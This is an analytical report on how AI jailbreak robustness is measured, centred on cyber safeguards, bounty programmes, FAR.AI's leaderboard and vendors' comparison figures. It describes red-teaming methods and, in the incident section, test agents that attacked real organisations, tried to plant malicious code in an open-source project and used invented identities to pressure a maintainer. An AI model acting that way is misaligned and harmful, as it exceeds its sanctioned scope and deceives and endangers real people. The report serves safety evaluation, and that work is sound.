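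After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It published its four categories of cyber request at the same time, so researchers can check whether a finding counts before writing it up. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) is out of scope, and Anthropic publishes those prompts anyway. Clear rules should reduce arguments about whether a report describes a real failure, but they don't settle whether or when the company must fix it, which was FAR.AI's other complaint.

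### When a test reached real people

AISI also runs capability tests with the safeguards off, and in July 2026 one of them went wrong.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which seven models made 122 runs at a challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately allowed access to the open internet, both common practice at the time. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

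In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

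Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't built its monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran, so it detected the traffic only afterwards.

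AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and it is building finer network controls into its simulated networks. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI tightened its testing arrangements in August, before Astra's release, by isolating test environments and restricting network access. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

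The same precautions matter when the safeguards are on, because a red team that finds a jailbreak that works throughout a long task has an agent with much the same abilities as the one in AISI's July test. But stricter isolation makes the test less realistic, since real attackers give their agents internet access. An agent that can't download a tool it needs may fail at a task it could complete with internet access, and the testers could then wrongly credit the safeguard for the failure.

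## Numbers used to express robustness

In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol would cost an attacker more than $14,000. AISI's expert testers found such jailbreaks for the same model in every round of testing, often within hours. Both results can be right because FAR.AI and AISI ran different kinds of attack and reported their results in different units. Testers mostly express robustness (how well safeguards hold under attack) as a refusal rate, an attack success rate, the chance of withstanding a set number of attempts, the hours an expert needs, or the money an attacker needs. Each of these measures depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

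### Refusal rate

The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a system refuses. It reflects real misuse only to the extent that the set resembles the requests attackers make.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that combines a model's refusal rate with the share of harmless requests it answers, to avoid rewarding over-refusal. Refusals get more weight. One of the index's five component tests covers cybersecurity. But the index includes only requests that have no legitimate use and involve harms almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out the dual-use requests that make cyber policy difficult.

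Artificial Analysis tests closed models as customers use them, through the developers' services. Its refusal rates therefore aren't comparable with the 91.5% that OpenAI reported for Astra without its classifiers.

Refusing plainly worded requests is weak evidence that a system will resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested four models on 72 harmful cyber requests without any jailbreak. The researchers repeated each request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave real help. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one and Grok 4.5 answered three. Gemini did slightly better than Sol on this test, but when the researchers added jailbreaks, they found universal ones for Gemini in the cyber domain and none for Sol.

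### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get real help under a given attack. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it is roughly 100% minus the refusal rate, so Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would correspond to an attack success rate of 8.5%. The true figure is lower if some of the replies that weren't refusals were useless.

When testers use more than one attack, they can calculate the success rate in several ways. Suppose a tester tries ten jailbreaks on 100 requests. One jailbreak works on 80 of the requests, and the other nine each work on only one request, a different one of the remaining 20. The average success rate is 8.9%, the best jailbreak's rate is 80%, and the share of requests that at least one jailbreak unlocks is 89%. A developer could publish 8.9% and a critic 89% from the same data. For a universal jailbreak, the best jailbreak's rate matters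 most, because an attacker will use the best technique and drop the others.

Attack success rates also change with the length of the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A ranking of models based on single-message attacks may therefore not hold for longer conversations.

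### Withstanding every attempt

Attackers can usually try more than once, and one success may be all they need. OpenAI therefore reports a worst-case defender success rate for Astra, which counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The attackers in this test adjusted their approach over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite unlike those in its training. Like the 91.5%, this result covers only the model's own refusals.

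A system with a high success rate against individual attempts can still be likely to fail over many attempts. If it withstands each attempt with 99% probability and the attempts are independent, the probability that it withstands 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of withstanding all 100, it would need to withstand each one with about 99.9% probability.

If attempts were independent, a system that withstands 99% of them would have a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row. Real attempts are seldom independent, so this estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose a system always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99, however often someone asks. It still withstands 99% of attempts on average, but its chance of withstanding 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request is also 99%, not 37%. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each failure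 might well succeed more often than the 37% implies. Testers therefore can't calculate the worst-case rate over n attempts from the average per attempt, and have to measure it by making n attempts.

Attempts to break a model can be far from independent, as public competitions show. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 participants, or 2.8% per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them, about 26%, broke a model. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and between models must also matter a lot.

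Per-attempt rates are still useful for comparing systems under the same attacks. In November, Gray Swan measured a 2.9% chance per attempt of breaking the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Those figures are for biological misuse, though, and safeguards can be much stronger in one domain than another.

### When every attempt fails

If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The bound is close to three divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

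If 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, another tester could still succeed with the same effort. The true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, the upper bound at 95% confidence, and at that rate a second tester making another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt that was tested. A thousand failures by an automated attacker don't bound how often a skilled person would succeed. The roughly 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 would give a bound of 0.003% for universal jailbreaks if they were independent random samples of what attackers will try. They almost certainly weren't, so the evidence is a good deal weaker than that.

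### Expert hours

Expert hours measure how long skilled testers take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies notes in *State of Jailbreaks* that such jailbreaks let users carry out harmful processes that take many interactions with the model. The hours spent finding one therefore better approximate a serious attacker's effort than a score on a set of separate questions does.

The main weakness of these figures is that each usually comes from one search, and luck strongly affects how long a search takes. If a tester has the same chance of success every hour, a search that succeeds after six hours, as AISI's did for GPT-5.5, is compatible with a true average time to success of anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours (a 95% confidence interval). Failed searches are also hard to interpret. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the average might still be as low as 13 hours. Real testers' chances change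 as they learn, but the uncertainty is roughly that large. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate.

An hours figure also describes only the first discovery. Once somebody has found a jailbreak and shared it, the next attacker needs minutes.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Money is a useful unit for robustness because it can reflect both the price of each attempt and the number of attempts an attacker needs. FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard and a proposed minimum standard for safeguards on 29 July 2026. The researchers tested four models, Gemini in the week of 29 June and the others in the week of 13 July.

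The candidate jailbreaks combined techniques from a set of 67, most of them adapted from public sources. 1,000 combinations were chosen at random from hundreds of millions of possibilities, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. Every model was tested on the same 1,500 candidates.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technically specific and half more general but plainly harmful. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half were then tested on 24 different requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

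| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates, any domain | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates, any domain | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spend per universal jailbreak found by random search, any domain | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Cyber only: estimated cost with a cheap first screen | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
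| Cyber only: estimated cost without the screen | $954 | $6,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The researchers also found no universal jailbreaks for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models weren't always more robust. Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every domain except biology, where the expert-guided search found ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

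The success rate depended heavily on how the candidates were chosen. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert red-teamer's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the candidates to any model, so general knowledge of what tends to work raised the share 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A success rate therefore means little without a description of who chose the attacks.

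Still, random search was good at identifying the weak points. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, random candidates mostly did best in the same domains as the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.93).

For cybersecurity, one reason for the divide may be that some services block requests before the model writes anything. When cyber requests were sent without a jailbreak, Fable 5's service blocked all of them this way, Sol's blocked 81% of the technical ones and 94% of the general ones, and Gemini's and Grok's blocked none. This fits the view that separate classifiers add a lot of protection, but four models are a small sample. Sol also withstood every chemical attack, although its service blocked under 3% of chemical requests sent without a jailbreak before the model replied, so this kind of blocking is evidently not the only defence that works.

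### From jailbreaks to dollars

The headline figures of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks from the random search of Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650 in total.

An average of this kind can make a model look too cheap to break if many of the jailbreaks are minor variants of one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an imagined attacker who works through the candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

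cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

The price per attempt is what the AI company charges for one query. The attacker tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. A candidate that passes gets 95 more attempts, because it takes 103 in total to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and a 20% risk of rejecting the better one. If s is the average chance that a candidate passes the first screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95s attempts per candidate.

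The researchers estimate each candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the longer test, then divide the size of the pool by the sum of these chances to get the number of candidates tried. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates are all distinct and rises as they overlap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs two cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, the chances of passing both tests add up to 20 across 1,000 candidates, and the redundancy factor is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and works through 50 candidates, for a total of 875 attempts. Multiplying this by the redundancy factor and the cost per attempt gives a total cost of about $26.

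If no candidate is a universal jailbreak, the total approaches zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. The researchers then use the rule of three to replace the total with 3.0 and report the result as a lower bound, which is $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol. They interpret this to mean that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least that much to find it.

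That interpretation is too strong because the formula estimates an average cost, and a lucky attacker may pay far less. If the true average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending $1,500 or less.

The bound also depends heavily on how much testing FAR.AI did. Under the formula, ten times as many failed candidates would raise the bound roughly tenfold for the same model. The published bound is $14,200 in every case where the search found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the formula includes each model's own price per attempt. The bound therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is more robust. Price is a problem for the other estimates too, since a company that doubled its price per query would double its apparent robustness without improving its safeguards.

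Different methods can give different costs from the same data. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, which seems to be a simple average like the $58. The formula gives $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the screen. The announcement treats cyber as Grok's weakest domain, but by the formula cyber was the most expensive to break of the four domains in which Grok broke.

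The announcement also contrasts $58 with more than $14,000 and describes the gap as over a hundredfold. This compares a simple average with a bound from the formula. The gaps are still very large when the formula is used for both, with Fable 5 or Sol costing at least 69 times as much to break in the cyber domain as Grok and at least 24 times as much as Gemini. But the announcement is wrong that the $58 attack worked "across every domain", since the figure requires success in only one and neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

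Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the formula, and the order of the models never changed. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and Fable 5 and Sol cost far more than either. I would trust that order much more than the dollar amounts, which leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and aren't what a jailbreak would sell for.

### Errors of the automated grader

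The test produced too many replies for people to read, so a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded them. The model scored whether each reply complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed on all three.

To check the grader, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand. The grader's labels matched theirs on 89% of the replies. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. It was more accurate in the cyber domain, where it counted none of the 92 failed attacks as successes and missed five of the 44 real successes (11.4%).

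These figures are probably somewhat too high. The staff took a second, blind look only at the 84 replies where they had disagreed with the grader. This corrected some human mistakes, but it could only raise the measured agreement, because nobody rechecked the replies where the staff and the grader had agreed but might both have been wrong.

Missed successes make the 75% threshold harder to reach. If the grader misses 11.4% of real successes, a cyber jailbreak has to work on about 85% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average. Some biology jailbreaks did reach the threshold against Grok 4.3, so the grader must miss fewer successes for some attacks than for others. Still, the grader's misses may partly explain why no universal biology jailbreaks were found for the four main models.

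This matters less for the cyber comparison. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't change the relative results, and an 11% miss rate can hardly explain a difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. But the miss rate comes entirely from replies by Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample also included 200 replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none contained a real success, so the grader's miss rate on models like these is unknown.

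### Attacks that adapt to the target

The leaderboard's most important limitation is that it excludes attacks that adapt to the target. Each candidate attack was fixed in advance, including its follow-up messages, which did not depend on the model's replies. The researchers left out every method that queries a model repeatedly and uses the replies to improve the attack, because running them for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much.

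This omission favours the strongest systems. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Zero successes in 1,000 random candidates therefore suggest that at most about 0.3% of such combinations would break Fable 5 or Sol, but they don't limit what a persistent expert could do. The AISI testers who repeatedly broke Sol could adapt their attacks.

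The cyber test also covered only six categories: stolen credentials, denial of service, network intrusion, data theft, malware and gaining higher privileges on a system. None was specifically about finding unknown vulnerabilities or writing exploits for them, the abilities that most worry OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers avoided requests with a plausible legitimate use, so the results don't show how well each company handles dual-use work.

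All the tests used ordinary chat, without tools or long agentic tasks. The graders checked whether a reply was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct or would have helped an attacker do something new. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that the more capable a model is, the less jailbreaks reduce its abilities, and plan to measure capability in later versions.

These limits affect the two groups of models differently. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leaderboard shows that cheap, fixed attacks were enough to get specific answers to most of the harmful cyber requests, and adaptive attacks could only make that result worse. For Fable 5 and Sol, it shows only that the fixed attacks weren't enough. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

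## Showing that one safeguard is stronger than another

FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and graded the answers in the same way, so it could say that Grok 4.5 was easier to jailbreak. More often, a company compares its own new model with an older one and claims that its safeguard has improved. Such a comparison measures the safeguard only if the two models have the same policy on what to block, underlying ability and rate of false positives, and are tested with the same harmful requests, attackers and grader. A difference in any of these can make the safeguard appear to have improved when it has not.

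### What a fair comparison holds equal

Testers who apply different policies will count different numbers of failures in the same transcripts. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed what the model had done in all 11. In four of the sessions, the testers did get a working exploit, though not from Fable 5.1 alone. Under a stricter policy, some of the 11 might have counted as failures. A company that loosens its policy from one model to the next can therefore report fewer jailbreaks even if its safeguards are no stronger.

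The choice of harmful requests can change which model's safeguards appear stronger. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with two kinds of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Over all the categories, the attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. In the cybersecurity category, the rates were 9.2%, 0.3% and 1.2%. Fable 5.1 therefore appears far more robust than Opus 4.8 if only cyber requests are used, but less robust over the full range.

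Attackers improve over time, which can make a newer model look worse than it is. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and by then had a newer open-weight model to write the attacks. Some of the rise from 2.7% to 8.2% may come from this better attacker, so Franco trusts the direction of the change but not its size. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show how much of the rise the attacker caused, but Franco hasn't done so.

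The access that attackers are given also affects how strong a safeguard looks. The automated attacker that Anthropic used on Fable 5 could go back to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. Participants in the bounty programme couldn't do this, and they also couldn't connect their own software to the model to automate their attempts. Anthropic gives both limits as reasons for caution about the bounty's results. If a company tested its old safeguards with the automated attacker and its new ones with a bounty that had these limits, the new ones could look stronger even if they were the same as the old ones.

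The grader decides what counts as a success. Franco asked five AI models from different companies to judge each apparent success, and counted it only if at least four of them found the answer harmful. The same attacks give quite different success rates under other rules:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
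| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Requiring four judges instead of one cuts the rate for Opus 4.8 by 45%. A company that made its grader stricter between two reports would mistake the drop for progress if it compared the new figures with the old ones. The number of judges required also changes which model comes last. It is Opus 4.8 if one or two are enough, and Fable 5.1 if at least three must agree.

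Attack success rates depend on the model's ability as well as its safeguards, because an attack succeeds only if it gets past the safeguards and the model can then do the task. Suppose two systems have identical safeguards, which an attack gets past half the time. If one model can do 40% of the test tasks and the other can do 90%, the attack success rates are 20% and 45%. The second system is more dangerous even though its safeguards are no weaker. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Testers can also run each model without safeguards and report what share of that score an attacker still gets with the safeguards on.

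A company can also make a safeguard look stronger by having it block more requests of every kind. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of Franco's attack prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. The more persistent of the two attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, the rates were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack comes largely from declining to engage.

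This is a little unfair to Fable 5. Every request in the test was harmful, and safeguards are meant to block harmful requests. Not answering would be a defect only if Fable 5 also didn't answer harmless requests, and Franco's test set didn't include any.

### OpenAI's figures for Astra

OpenAI's best-known claim of this kind is that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced these figures two days before the release without describing the prompts. The figures probably come from the fixed set of jailbreak prompts in Astra's system card, though "evaluations" could also cover other tests. If they do come from that set, the comparison favours Astra, because attacker models wrote those prompts to beat earlier GPT models.

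Testing two models on jailbreaks developed against the older one can greatly favour the newer one. Suppose each model complies with 10% of all possible jailbreak prompts, and the two sets of prompts overlap only by chance. An attacker practises on the older model and keeps only the prompts that work. On a test made of those prompts, the older model refuses 0% and the newer one refuses about 90%, even though they are equally robust.

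OpenAI's set can't be that lopsided, since Sol refused 59% of the prompts. But the figures don't show how much of the gap of 32.5 percentage points comes from the way OpenAI built the test. OpenAI could find out by having the same attackers write a second set of prompts aimed at Astra and running both models on both sets. If the models were equally robust, Sol would refuse about the same share of the prompts aimed at Astra as Astra refuses of those aimed at Sol. If Astra were more robust, Sol would refuse a smaller share.

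Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI hadn't used in training. This guards against the possibility that a model has only learned one attacker's habits, without becoming harder to jailbreak in general. It doesn't remove the bias towards Astra, because the held-out attacker also targeted older models.

An overall refusal rate can also hide a lower rate on the held-out half, so that half should be reported separately. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, an overall rate of 91.5% would mean that it refused 83% of the prompts from the unfamiliar one. OpenAI's system card gives confidence intervals for the refusal rates, but these account only for random variation in which prompts were sampled, not for a bias that affects the whole set.

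OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is better evidence, and Astra beat its predecessors there too. Those attackers were also held out, and they adjusted to whichever model they faced, so the older models had no special disadvantage.

A stricter policy probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, because Sol's default restrictions were already nearly as strict as Astra's. It is less clear whether an increase in false positives explains some of it. OpenAI reports that across its general safety tests, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refuses fewer harmless ones. But those tests cover many subjects, and for cybersecurity OpenAI warned users to expect extra friction at launch. Astra is very probably harder to jailbreak than Sol, but the difference between 59% and 91.5% is a poor measure of how much harder.

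Comparing scores from two different system cards would be even worse. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so scores published for earlier models are generally not comparable with its latest scores. Instead, it reruns older models on the current tests, although it may use a later version of an older model than the one it first released.

### Anthropic's figures for Fable

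Anthropic's 400-turn automated attacker completed 73% of its tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The tasks, the attacker and its budget were the same for all three models. The attacker adapted to each model, so the test avoids the main bias in OpenAI's fixed set.

The comparison may also have favored Fable 5. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and it built the attacker used in this comparison as part of its work on the classifiers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the training data included this attacker's attempts. If so, the attacker wasn't held out, and Fable 5 had an advantage it wouldn't have against an outside attacker.

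The other weakness is that the two models' safeguards had different false positive rates. Fable 5 had a much wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model. Many of the test tasks were also simple, and Anthropic says some were as basic as encrypting files on a remote server. A classifier that blocks nearly everything related to security will stop such tasks even if it is no better at recognising attacks. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's cut-off until it blocked as many harmless requests as Opus 4.8's did, then run the attacker again. The result would probably be higher than 5%, though it is hard to believe it would get near 57%.

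Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 is fairer. By September, Anthropic had removed two tasks from the test, added seven and upgraded one of its graders. It ran both models on the new version, eight times each, instead of reusing the June figure for Fable 5, and found them comparably robust. The policy change between the two models, which allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, had little effect on this result because the tasks involved work that Anthropic means to block on both models, such as writing ransomware, stealing data on a large scale and exploiting known vulnerabilities.

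Anthropic also measured how often the safeguards block legitimate work. It sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. If a new safeguard stops as many attacks as the old one and blocks less legitimate work, it is better however one weighs security against convenience. Anthropic ran both tests itself, so the result still depends on its own attacker and labels. Even so, "comparably robust" with fewer false positives is stronger evidence of a better safeguard than a fall from 57% to 5% with many more false positives.

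### Why hours of testing are hard to compare

AISI's red team took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. AISI often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. These results may not be enough to show that Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards.

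AISI wrote in its statement for Anthropic's system card that the time and effort involved were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of Fable 5's safeguards, nor directly comparable to its tests of other models. AISI had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks, so some of that time went into building tools. It was also still working when Anthropic released the model, so two days is only a lower limit on the time a full jailbreak would have taken. Access may also have differed, since AISI could see the reasoning of Sol's monitor, but Anthropic doesn't report giving it a similar view of Fable 5's classifiers.

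Even under identical conditions, a single search on each system can establish little, because luck could produce a large difference. As a rough estimate, suppose testers have a constant chance of finding a jailbreak each hour. With one successful search on each of two systems, one search would have to take at least 39 times as long as the other for the testers to be 95% confident that one system is harder to break. With five successful searches on each, a ratio of about 3.7 between the average times is enough.

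AISI's comparison of two biological safeguards only just meets this standard. One took 10 minutes to break and the other more than 7 hours, a ratio of at least 42. Computer Weekly called the change a significant improvement, which is probably right. In Davies's comparison between companies, the same team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. That tenfold difference could easily be luck if the team searched only once per model, but it is much more convincing if they saw the same pattern repeatedly.

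A better experiment would give several teams the same tasks and the same view of both systems. Half the teams would start with one system and half with the other, because a team that has already broken one will be quicker with the next. If a team hadn't broken a system after 40 hours, the researchers would record its result as "more than 40 hours" rather than leave it out. This would be expensive, since 10 teams spending up to 40 hours on each of two systems could use 800 hours of expert work. But companies have already paid for testing on a similar scale that produced results they couldn't compare.

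### Comparing whole curves

A company usually publishes one catch rate and one false-positive rate for a classifier, but both depend on where it sets the cut-off. Suppose an old classifier catches 90% of attacks and blocks 1% of legitimate requests. Its replacement catches 95% and blocks 4%. The company can truthfully announce that it has halved the share of attacks that get through. But the old classifier might have caught 97% if the company had lowered its cut-off until it also blocked 4% of legitimate requests. In that case, the company would have done better to keep the old classifier and lower its cut-off.

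Testers can avoid this mistake by trying each classifier at many cut-offs and plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of legitimate requests blocked. If one classifier's curve is higher everywhere, that classifier is better. If the curves cross, which one is better depends on how many legitimate requests the company is willing to block. Attackers are rare among the users of a popular model, so the part of the curve where very few legitimate requests are blocked matters most, and a classifier that is better only when it blocks a tenth of them isn't much use.

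A curve is harder to draw for a complete safeguard stack, because a model's trained refusals have no cut-off to adjust. But some products have more than one setting. Astra, for example, has a stricter mode for high-risk accounts, so OpenAI could report at least two points for it. The attackers would have to start again at each setting, because a jailbreak that fails against a strict cut-off may need only a small change to work.

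Which of two safeguards is stronger can also depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, independently of the others. A second system always answers 5% of harmful requests and never answers the rest. For a single attempt at a random request, the first system is safer, with a 2% chance of failing compared with 5%. After 100 attempts at the same request, the chance that the first system has failed at least once is 87%, while the chance for the second is still 5%. OpenAI's adaptive test of Astra gives results for a range of attempt budgets, so readers can see whether the safeguard that is stronger at a small budget is still stronger at a larger one.

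### Retesting old and new versions

Rerunning known jailbreaks on each new model, or regression testing, provides little evidence of whether a safeguard has improved. Every jailbreak in the collection beat some earlier version. A new model can only tie or do better than a version that failed against all of them, even if it has many new weaknesses. A failed regression test can therefore prove that something got worse, but a company shouldn't treat a pass as proof of progress.

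Regression tests should also include harmless requests. Running a fixed set of legitimate security tasks after every update would reveal a rise in false positives before customers noticed it. Such a rise followed the fix for the Amazon jailbreak.

A held-out attacker becomes less useful once a developer has studied its successes and trained a model to resist them. The attacker is no longer independent, so the model will look stronger against it than against a new attacker. Developers therefore need a supply of new attackers, or an outside party that does not share its methods. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, and it tests each new release on them.

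The best outside check is to have the same testers attack both versions of a system. Anthropic did some of this for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs had spent about ten days on two lines of attack against Fable 5's safeguards, mostly using a close copy of them on Opus 4.8, and had exploited a Firefox vulnerability. In 74 hours with Fable 5.1, it got no complete exploit from the model alone. This suggests that the newer safeguards are at least as strong, although the copy wasn't identical to the real system. A second company, 10a Labs, failed to break either version, but Anthropic reports its effort as 20 hours for the first test and more than 6,700 prompts for the second, which makes the two hard to compare. Recording both hours and prompts for each test would have avoided this problem.

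Gray Swan also attacked Fable 5.1 with tasks that Gray Swan wrote. Tasks from outside the developer are useful because a developer may have trained its classifiers on something similar to its own tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

AISI could have provided the most interesting retest, since it had an unfinished jailbreak of Fable 5 to try again. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also doesn't list AISI among the outside testers of Fable 5.1's safeguards, so the public can't tell whether the approach that was making progress in June would still have worked in September.

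### A floor is not a ranking

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, alongside its leaderboard. The standard requires a model to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent all the listed types of jailbreak, whether already known or easy to discover, from reliably getting operational help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers can meet the standard entirely with defences their competitors already use.

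Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing doesn't guarantee a model is secure. The standard also can't rank the models that pass. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, so the standard doesn't distinguish between them. Yet Anthropic's automated attacker did far better against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. Even if much of that gap comes from Fable 5's wider safety margin, the two systems don't resist attacks equally well. Fixed attacks like FAR.AI's can identify the weakest safeguards but can't measure differences among stronger ones.

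Below the floor, the leaderboard can be more informative. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 about two weeks apart with the same candidate jailbreaks, requests and grader. The newer model's safeguards did better in biology, but did no better or did worse in the other four domains, including cyber. A single score for each model would have hidden this difference between domains.

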